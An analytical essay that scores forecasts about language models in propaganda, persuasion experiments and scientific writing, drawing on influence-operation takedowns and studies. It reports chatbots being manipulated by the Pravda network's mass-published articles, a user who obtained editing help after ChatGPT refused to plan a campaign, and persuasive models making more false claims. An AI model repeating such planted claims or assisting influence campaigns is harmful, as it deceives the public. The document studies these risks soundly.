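In October 2021, 30 specialists in AI, influence operations and policy met for two days to discuss how language models would help propagandists. The organisers, from OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, published their own conclusions in January 2023 in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). The paper divides the possible effects using a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François. *Actors* are the people behind a campaign, *behaviour* is how they run it, and *content* is what they publish. Investigators look at all three because a campaign can be deceptive in one respect and genuine in another, as when real activists use fake accounts.

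Goldstein and colleagues predicted changes in the actors, behaviour and content of propaganda campaigns. Cheaper writing would attract more propagandists, of more kinds, and firms that sell propaganda as a service would become more important. Campaigns would grow larger, existing tactics would become cheaper, and new tactics would emerge, such as chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time. Messages would become more credible, and propaganda would be harder to discover.

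They committed to five of the seven changes, writing that they "believe" language models will improve content, cut costs, increase scale, introduce new forms of deception and lead more political actors to consider such campaigns. Those five can be scored even though their summary table labels all seven "potential", which would normally make them impossible to score. They presented the other two, a larger role for hired firms and lower discoverability, only as possibilities, so those two deserve less credit if they came true.

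Most of the predictions depend on cost. Suppose a propagandist earns *w* an hour and writes *H* posts in that time, so each post costs *w*/*H*. A model drafts posts for *c* each, a person can review *R* drafts an hour, and a share *p* of the drafts is good enough to use. One usable post then takes 1/*p* drafts on average, and costs

(*c* + *w*/*R*) / *p*

Once someone else has paid to train the model, *c* is close to zero, and using the model is cheaper whenever *R*/*H* > 1/*p*. If one draft in five is usable, the propagandist saves money as long as a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which Goldstein and colleagues considered a very moderate assumption. Even if every draft is usable, the propagandist still has to pay someone to read them, which is the limit OpenAI had described in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Costs fall much further only if the operators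 stop checking the drafts.

Goldstein and colleagues also listed things they couldn't predict, including when easy tools for generating text would become publicly available. They wrote that in 2022 no free online tool could produce text of the best available quality at scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT before their report appeared. The report cites a news story published about two weeks after the launch, so they were still revising it then.

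They did, however, expect easy text tools to cause an "earlier and broader uptick" in machine-written propaganda, just as fake profile pictures had become common in influence operations once websites offered them to anyone. This forecast was right. Researchers tracking Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, counted 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them made with AI. The researchers attributed the increase to free consumer tools, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

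### The seven predictions scored

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Cannot be scored | Known operators are varied, but nobody has a reliable count from before and after |
| A larger role for hired firms | Partly right | Firms do this work with language models, but the trend began earlier |
| Larger campaigns | Right | One site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting a model |
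| Cheaper existing tactics | Right | Operators use models to translate, rewrite and produce comments in bulk |
| New tactics | Partly right | Some appeared, but the clearest case of a one-to-one chatbot comes from fraud |
| More credible messages | Cannot be scored | The best field test compared machine text with professional writing, not with propagandists' own |
| Less discoverable propaganda | Cannot be scored | Investigators can count only the operations they find |

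Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident in the broader forecast behind all seven, that language models would be useful for influence operations, and they were right. The analytics company Graphika studied nine established operations, some of which it linked to the Chinese and Russian governments, and found that all nine had increasingly adopted generative AI. The operations often used it badly, according to the NBC News story *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025).

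### Who runs the campaigns

Goldstein and colleagues predicted that there would be more propagandists, partly because of what individuals had already done with language models. In 2019 a medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. In 2022 a researcher trained a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post there more than 30,000 times. They reasoned that if one person could do this, political groups could too.

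Later cases involve a wide range of operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described activity that appeared to come from China, Russia, Iran and the Philippines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added a network that defended the Russian leader of an alleged cult after police arrested him in Argentina. But operators were already varied before ChatGPT. Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred influence operations from dozens of countries since 2016. More reports since then could mean that there are more propagandists or just more investigators, and companies that build language models have only recently begun publishing such reports.

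The evidence about hired firms is better. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation detection company Alethea, said that AI had cut the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to offer these services. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traced one campaign to what was probably a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. An operator for Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients. The network also used ChatGPT to work on plans for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

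These cases show firms using language models, but not that the models made the business grow, so the prediction by Goldstein and colleagues is only partly right. They had also written that political actors were increasingly hiring such firms, independently of progress in AI.

### Output before and after a site adopted a model

The best evidence on scale comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional. Until September 2023 its operators copied stories from other outlets, mostly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the outlet's name with their own. On 20 September they began using a language model to rewrite stories, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the two periods in *Generative propaganda*,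 using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used its earlier, busier period for the comparison to avoid exaggerating the increase. They couldn't rule out other changes at the same time, such as more staff, and they didn't know what the operation cost. Still, the timing fits the forecast, which Goldstein and colleagues had published only eight months before the switch.

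The operators evidently did not check everything. They published some articles that still contained the model's notes to its user, including one that the text favoured Republicans and Donald Trump and showed Democrats in a negative light. Another note identified the model as GPT-3, although language models do not reliably identify their own version. Other leaked notes show that the model also scored news stories for importance, apparently to automate some of the editorial work of choosing which ones to rewrite.

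The site also covered a wider range of subjects after the switch. Its operators had previously needed sources that already had the political slant they wanted, but now they could have the model add the slant to a mainstream article or translate a Russian one. Articles about crime and guns became more common, even after Wack and colleagues accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel, though the researchers could not tell whether the operators intended this.

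Large output didn't require a language model, however. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, and for more than five of those months it only copied articles. That average is two-thirds of the Internet Research Agency's weekly output in 2016, although copying an article takes far less work than making an original post or meme. The language model let DC Weekly's operators produce more text that appeared original, in the tone they wanted.

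People in Taiwan and India who create political content or defend against it also described savings in effort when Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed them for *Generative Propaganda* (2025). The researchers found that efficiency was a main concern and that attention to deceptive fake videos had overshadowed it. OpenAI's cases include operators who used ChatGPT to translate articles, write dozens of short comments at once and prepare lists of links. Together with DC Weekly, these cases support the prediction that existing tactics would become cheaper. But none of them includes Goldstein and colleagues' own example, testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others.

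### Chatbots as a tactic and a target

Goldstein and colleagues' main example of a new tactic was a chatbot that talks to people individually and tries to win them over. The clearest example in OpenAI's reports comes from a scam. A network that probably operated from Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent its targets to Telegram. There, a mix of further automation and people using ChatGPT pressed them for money. OpenAI estimated that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. A scammer can earn money from a single successful conversation, whereas a propagandist usually needs to influence many people, which may be why the tactic appeared in scams first.

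According to an article that Detector Media summarised, the Chinese company GoLaxy used AI to build profiles of hundreds of American lawmakers and public figures, and could then write propaganda suited to each person's psychology and politics. This ability doesn't show how many people received such messages or what effect they had.

Goldstein and colleagues also mentioned that propagandists might manipulate other companies' harmless chatbots into spreading their message, and gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language in 2016. A newer tactic is to publish so many articles that chatbots find them when searching for answers or learn from them in training. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit of ten leading chatbots, which repeated false claims from the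 Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, 33% of the time.

That figure applies to questions about claims the network was already spreading. It doesn't show how often ordinary users ask such questions, or whether a chatbot got a claim from the network rather than another source. The forecast that propagandists might manipulate chatbots was right, but Goldstein and colleagues mentioned it only briefly and gave more space to chatbots that propagandists would run themselves.

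### Reach

A campaign can produce far more text without reaching more people. OpenAI rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020. The scale runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. In category 3, content has reached several communities on several platforms, and in category 4 it has reached mainstream media. The table covers six operations that OpenAI disclosed in 2026.

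| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against American tariffs and technology policy | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, a fake Russian-run think tank | Promotional posts | Few views per post | Low 3 |
| Rybar, Russia | Posts and batches of comments | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from a single prompt | High 3 |
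| Russian campaign in Africa | Long articles and posts | Articles on African news sites; almost no social media following | Low 4 |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader, Argentina | Articles, translations and comments | Articles on regional news sites; fewer than ten reactions to a typical post | Low 4 |
| Social Research Center, a Russian front in Latin America | Internal reports | First operation OpenAI had rated this high | 5 |

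The operation with the highest rating was Russian and used ChatGPT mainly for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described it in October 2026. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to write campaign material, and they used them instead to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that much of what the operation's centre published was original research by staff in Latin America who did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI's report also described an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence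 ops busted* (2026) gave the same figure.

Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to remove the need for risky shortcuts such as plagiarism and hiring unwitting freelancers. They described two earlier Russian operations, one that was exposed when its invented journalists plagiarised each other and another when its freelancers looked into who was paying them. But the Social Research Center still hired people who didn't know whom they worked for, and the Burke Institute still plagiarised. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI reported that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copies. Real researchers and real articles make a front organisation more credible, which may be worth more to its operators than cheap text.

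The Rybar case helps to separate the effect of a post's text from the effect of the account that publishes it. One prompt produced seven posts, and six accounts on X published one each. The most-viewed post came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. Six posts are a small sample, but they all came from the same model at the same moment, so OpenAI reasonably concluded that the number of followers mattered more than who or what had written the text. CSET's 2021 advice therefore looks sound. CSET recommended acting against fake accounts and other means of distribution instead of trying to establish who wrote each message, because machine-written text was hard to recognise.

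DC Weekly fits the same pattern. It helped spread more than a dozen carefully fabricated stories, the best known of which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated that claim on social media. The site's thousands of rewritten news stories probably served to make it look real. The predictions about scale were therefore right that propagandists would produce more, but how many people they reached still depended mostly on established accounts, news outlets and a few well-made false stories.

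### Credibility and detection

Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to help most where propagandists lacked knowledge of their audience's language or culture. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine from before and after DC Weekly's switch, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This doesn't test the prediction, because the earlier articles were copied from established outlets rather than written by Russian operators struggling with English. On the Burke Institute's website, an article that did not come from ChatGPT called Germany's governing parties the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. This is the kind of mistake Goldstein and colleagues had in mind. The institute's operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian from their social media comments, but no study has measured how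 much more credible this made the comments.

Forecasters expected propaganda to become harder to discover because a model can repeat the same message in different words each time. Investigators had often found networks of fake accounts because they posted identical text, known as copypasta. Rewording did make DC Weekly's articles harder to trace. Wack and colleagues could match every article from before the switch word for word to its source, but searches for phrases from the later articles found nothing, so they had to match stories by their facts, quotations and images. Some operators also try to hide signs of machine writing. In two of OpenAI's cases, articles appeared online without the long dashes that ChatGPT often uses, and in one case removing them had left garbled sentences.

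Using a company's model also creates new evidence that Goldstein and colleagues' prediction did not take into account. OpenAI can compare what an account generated with what later appears online, and operators have pasted their plans, budgets and reports to superiors into ChatGPT. The Burke Institute investigation began with machine-written social media posts and led to the whole organisation. Propagandists who run a model on their own computers leave no such record. OpenAI learned of a Chinese police-linked campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi because a user asked ChatGPT to help plan it. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with a progress report to edit. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the user's reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

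The number of known operations can't show whether propaganda has become harder to discover, because it depends on both how many operations exist and what share investigators find. If the number of operations rose from 100 to 300 while the share discovered fell from 50% to 20%, the number of known cases would rise from 50 to 60 even though propaganda had become much harder to discover. Undiscovered operations also affect the other verdicts. Clumsy operations are easier to catch, so the known cases probably understate how well propagandists use language models and how many people they reach. Most of the cases here also come from OpenAI, which is best placed to detect misuse of its own models and has a commercial interest in showing that it catches the people responsible.

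## Forecasts that machine-written text would change minds and elections

Forecasts about machine-written propaganda often treated three claims as one: that readers would find the text credible, that it would change their views, and that it would change elections or a society's shared beliefs. These claims need to be judged separately, because readers can believe a news story without changing their opinions, and a campaign that shifts many opinions slightly may not change who wins.

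### Whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested the first claim in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues published the results alongside OpenAI's own findings. Three sizes of GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its first paragraph or two. Each model wrote 20 versions, and the researchers showed readers only the three or four most readable. Readers considered the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They considered the two larger models' stories credible around 75% of the time, statistically similar to the result for real New York Times articles.

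Kreps and McCain then ran the test again without choosing the best stories. Each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average score was 6.07 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.91 for the largest. All three are above the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so readers found a typical story somewhat more credible than not.

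Their comments help explain the scores. One reader complained that a story made no sense because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But many who noticed errors or missing sources excused them because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Some suspected "fake news", yet nobody said that the author might not be human.

OpenAI was therefore right to worry that GPT-2 could write credible fake news when a person selected the stories, but the evidence was weaker without that selection.

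### The effect of hand-picking

If the quality of a model's stories follows a bell curve, and a person who judges quality as readers do picks the best three of 20, those three will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's mean, better than roughly nine in ten of its stories. A test of such stories measures the model's best output, as chosen by a human editor.

Hand-picking also hides differences between models. If a share *p* of a model's stories is convincing, the chance of finding at least one convincing story among *n* is

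1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model writes a good story 10% of the time, someone choosing from 20 of its stories has an 88% chance of finding at least one good one, compared with 99.9% for a model that succeeds 30% of the time. Hand-picking therefore makes the two models look almost equally good, even though the second is three times as reliable.

Picking the best drafts by hand doesn't make the results false, since propagandists can do the same. But the results support forecasts about people working with a model, and are only weak evidence about a program that publishes whatever it writes.

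The same caution applies to CSET's test of GPT-3 in 2021. CSET surveyed about 1,700 people on the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. The share opposed to sanctions doubled after people read five short messages against them, which GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected.

A doubling is also hard to interpret by itself. Opposition doubles whether it rises from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, and messages written by people might have had as large an effect.

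### Comparisons with human propaganda

Josh Goldstein, who had led the report on the 2021 workshop, later compared GPT-3 with real propagandists. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) summarised the experiment. The researchers took six articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border. To provide a baseline, American respondents first said how far they agreed with four of the six claims without having read anything about them. They then read articles by people or by GPT-3.

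Goldstein found that GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as articles propagandists had actually used. They became more persuasive when people edited the instructions and selected the best output. CSET's claim that a human-machine team could change readers' views was right, and the comparison with real propaganda strengthens it.

Machine-written messages can also affect views on subjects that divide Americans along party lines. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which such messages shifted attitudes on policies including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. The shifts from a single message tend to be small. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review of the research, messages by GPT-3 raised support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control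 by about 2% to 4%. The review concluded that language models' main potential was to produce persuasive text cheaply at roughly a human level, rather than to produce better text than campaigns already had.

### From messages to conversations

That conclusion dealt mostly with text that people read once. The organisers of the 2021 workshop had also expected chatbots to try to persuade people one at a time. A group led by Kobi Hackenburg, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has since run the largest tests of that idea.

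In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten percentage points means that average agreement was ten points higher, not that ten people in a hundred changed sides.

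Conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5, a conversation was 52% more persuasive than a message. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect, which is considerable for a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes.

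Views about candidates moved less. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, the main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Scientific American reported that the chatbots moved people's preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, which one of the researchers called "not a huge effect". The shift was larger among people who initially preferred the other candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, noted that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes.

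Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could be different. People might be less guarded with a chatbot that hid its purpose, but they would also be free to end the conversation.

### Personal details and factual claims

Many people expected propaganda to become more persuasive once models could tailor it to each reader. Such tailoring had become notorious after the company Cambridge Analytica used data from 50 million Facebook users to target political advertisements in 2016. The remaining obstacle was writing a separate message for every voter, which language models seemed able to do.

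Tailoring messages to individual readers has so far made them little more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 information about each reader and found that its tailored messages were not statistically more persuasive than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result in the United States. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which were large enough to detect a small benefit, found an average gain of 0.43 points across three ways of using personal data, some of which involved training the model on it. No method gained more than one point.

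Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the British experiments found a large advantage for conversation. The British result deserves more weight because its sample was larger, though it comes from one country and mostly from policy questions.

The number of factual claims mattered much more to persuasion than personal details. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the models shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

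Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help persuade people, since one model made more false claims when the researchers told it to invent information but did not become more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

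Early forecasters had focused mainly on model size. Among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, and across all the models a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Extra training in persuasion also raised a small, publicly downloadable model's effect from about six points to nine, so a propagandist doesn't need the largest model.

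### Chatbots against people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with increasingly skilled people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows effects in points of agreement compared with a neutral chat, and its last column shows how much further the chatbots shifted people's views.

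| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Best tenth or so of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The chatbots' lead came largely from speed and length, which let them give people many more arguments. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the chatbots to human length and speed, they did only as well as the coached debaters.

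The result applies to typed conversation, but campaigns also use other methods, such as video. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds and found them about equally persuasive across three issues. Stronger models have since been released, but short videos have the advantage that people will watch them without having agreed to discuss politics.

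Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

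The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Nearly all the forecasts, and most of the experiments, concern persuasion. A campaign that used chatbots to get its existing supporters to act could have an effect that studies of opinion would miss.

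The forecast that machine-written text would change people's views was right. By 2026, chatbots could do this without an editor, which went further than the early studies suggested. CSET had needed people to select GPT-3's messages for its study.

### From an experiment to an election

To change an election, a campaign has to reach voters outside a paid survey, and the effect has to last until they vote. A rough estimate of the change in a candidate's support is

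*r* × *e* × *k*

where *r* is the share of voters who have the conversation, *e* is the immediate effect and *k* is the proportion that survives until election day. Take the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters, treat it generously as a shift in votes, and assume that 40% of it lasts, as in the British experiments. If 5% of voters talked to the chatbot, support would change by 0.05 × 3.9 × 0.4, or about 0.08 points. To gain one full point, the campaign would have to talk to 64% of all voters. The other side could use a chatbot as well, and some of the effect would cancel out.

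Reach is the weakest part of this calculation. Participants in the experiments were paid for their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues said it was unclear how many people would choose to sustain a demanding political discussion with an AI without pay. Most of the influence operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 had trouble getting people even to react to a post.

But an effect of 0.08 points can decide a very close election, and nobody could detect it afterwards. A simple opinion poll would need almost a million respondents to have a margin of error of 0.1 points, and even then it could not separate a chatbot's effect from everything else in the campaign. A finding of "no evidence" that AI changed a result is therefore much stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones.

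### The dispute over exaggerated fears

Public concern went well beyond such evidence. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* reported a survey of 1,000 American adults about the 2024 presidential election, in which four out of five expressed some worry about AI's role in election misinformation. Their worry did not correlate with whether they had used tools such as ChatGPT, but was more closely linked to how much news they followed, particularly on television. This suggests that the worry came from news coverage, though news coverage can also inform people about a real danger.

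Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that the fears were overblown. They thought more misinformation would make little difference, because there was already plenty and the number of people who want it limits its spread. They thought better-made misinformation would not matter much either, since crude material already satisfied that demand. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would work as well as people feared.

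Studies of the 2024 elections mostly supported those who doubted that AI-generated content would change results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 election deepfakes, meaning realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI. They found that about half had no deceptive purpose, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied elections in Britain and elsewhere in Europe and found no evidence that AI-generated content had changed a result.

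These studies are a limited test of forecasts about language models. Seventy-eight cases is a small sample, and it contains only fakes that somebody noticed. Researchers can easily catalogue a false video that spreads publicly, but they can't count private chatbot conversations or comments that nobody suspects. Deepfakes are also mostly pictures and sound, while OpenAI, CSET and the workshop's organisers were concerned with text.

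So far, two of the three arguments have held up and the third has weakened. The doubts about tailoring look right, since the gain in the largest experiments was under half a point. The argument about quantity has also held up, because operations that published far more text didn't reach correspondingly more people. The argument about quality is weaker than it was in 2023, because it was mainly about better-made versions of existing material, and chatbots that answer a person's objections with a stream of factual claims are new. People also seek out general-purpose chatbots, sometimes to talk about politics, so a persuasive chatbot no longer needs a propagandist to find its audience. However, the experiments measured models that were told to persuade, and general-purpose chatbots are not normally told to win votes.

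Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) claim only that AI-generated content can match human-written content "in experimental settings" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, and the evidence goes no further. The claim that machine-written text would change elections cannot be scored. Anyone who expected a large and obvious effect on the 2024 elections was wrong, but the more careful forecasters had not predicted one. For example, the firm predictions from the 2021 workshop were about how propagandists would work, and none of them named an effect on votes.

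### Whether people still share the same facts

Okerlund and colleagues at Michigan made a broader forecast that didn't depend on propagandists. They expected people to use language models to get information that suited their own interests and values. They wrote that this tailored information "will erode shared realities" and that language models were likely to cause more social fragmentation than cable news had.

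Okerlund and colleagues based the comparison on the history of American television. For decades, most viewers watched the evening news on one of three networks, whose executives chose stories for the whole country. CNN began broadcasting news all day in 1980, and Fox News and MSNBC followed in 1996. Each channel came to serve a different audience, and the channels often covered different events, so their viewers disagreed about what was happening as well as what to do about it. A language model could take this further by filtering or rewriting the news for a single person. The researchers added that developers would have a reason to make the text as attention-grabbing as possible. They also thought that language models, unlike social media, would not create new communities to replace the old ones.

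The group also drew on the history of the printing press, which helped Martin Luther break the Catholic clergy's control over the Bible's teachings in Germany. They predicted that patients and activists would similarly use language models to challenge doctors, lawyers and scientists. Okerlund and colleagues welcomed much of this, but thought it would further weaken trust in institutions.

The forecast of eroded shared realities cannot be scored. The group named no measure and no date, and its comparison, "greater than cable news", cannot be checked without a figure for the effect of cable news, which the report did not supply. By the group's own account, Americans' trust in institutions and in one another was already falling before 2022. If it has continued to fall, that could be the old trend, and language models might have sped it up, slowed it down or had no effect.

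The persuasion experiments test the Michigan forecast only indirectly, because the researchers chose the position the chatbot argued, while the forecast was about users who choose for themselves and ask for what they want to hear. The experiments do show that chatbots can persuade people across political lines. In the comparison with human persuaders, 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. A chatbot that argued one position to everybody could therefore make opinions more alike.

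The forecast is also in tension with Okerlund and colleagues' expectation that a handful of large companies would control the technology, which resembles the era of three television networks more than the era of cable. Two neighbours who ask the same chatbot about an event may get the same facts in different words, depending on how far the model adapts its facts, and not just its tone, to the person asking. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing which people get access to a chatbot for news, then checking after several months whether those with access agreed less about basic facts than those without. They would also need to compare the effect with that of cable news, because the Michigan group predicted that language models would do more damage than cable news did.

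## Forecasts about writing, translating and summarising research

Okerlund and colleagues, the Michigan group, expected language models to affect most research tasks that involve text, from polishing English to finding and summarising earlier work. These forecasts are easier to check than the group's forecast about shared facts, for which it did not specify a measure, because scientists publish their writing and others can count the words in it.

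| Forecast of April 2022 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists would use models to improve their English | Right | By 2025 most biomedical papers showed signs of a model's help |
| English speakers would use them for generic passages, such as methods sections | Partly right | They do use models, but methods sections show the fewest signs |
| Models would be particularly useful to scholars from Commonwealth countries | Wrong | Use and gains were larger in East Asia |
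| Translation would be poor, especially for languages with few digitised texts | Cannot be scored for those languages | Figures on use don't measure accuracy, and they come from widely written languages |
| Scientists would stop using models to translate | Wrong | Many were still doing so in 2024, and journal editors accept it |
| These uses would raise questions about authorship | Right | Journals and conferences began making rules in 2023 |
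| English would become more dominant | Cannot be scored | A single figure for English-language journals shows no trend |
| Citations would fall overall | Cannot be scored | The main study measured which works authors cite, not how many |
| Models would favour highly cited articles | Wrong | People using an AI search tool opened less-cited papers |
| Summaries would lose caveats | Cannot be scored | Ratings of overall quality don't show which details are missing |

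### Counting excess words

Detectors classify one text at a time, so researchers usually estimate how widely a field uses language models by looking for words that the models overuse. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They projected each word's 2024 frequency from its earlier trend, compared that with its actual frequency, and found that "delves" was 28 times as common as expected.

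New research topics also change scientists' vocabulary, so Kobak and colleagues compared 2024 with earlier years in 15.1 million abstracts. They found up to 190 excess words in a single pandemic year and 454 in 2024. The pandemic's excess words were nearly all about its subject matter, such as "respiratory", while those of 2024 were mostly style words, such as "crucial" and "notably", which a new disease or method would not make more common in every specialty.

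*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates LLM use from words that appear more often than expected, such as "these". Based on its trend from 2018 to 2022, "these" would have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Models must therefore have helped with at least 17% of abstracts, and probably more, since some of the abstracts they edited would have contained "these" anyway.

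Let *h* be the share of unaided abstracts that contain the word, *m* the share of model-edited ones that do, and *u* the share of all abstracts that a model edited. The observed share is then

*q* = (1 − *u*)*h* + *um*

which gives *u* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*). Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so *u* is at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). For "these", that is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. If models put the word in only 80% of the abstracts they edit, the answer rises to 36%.

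Using a list of words instead of a single word brings the minimum estimate closer to the true figure, because nearly every model-edited text will contain at least one word on the list. In simulations where Holzwarth and colleagues knew the true figure, this method came within two percentage points of it.

### How many papers show signs of a model

Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 were written with help from language models. Holzwarth and colleagues put the figure for that year at 31%, using a different collection of papers and their newer method. They also found signs of a model's help in the full text of 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with the share reaching 89% that December. Such signs have more opportunities to appear in a full paper than in an abstract. Dmitry Kobak, who worked on both studies, at first suspected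 an error in the calculation, according to a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*.

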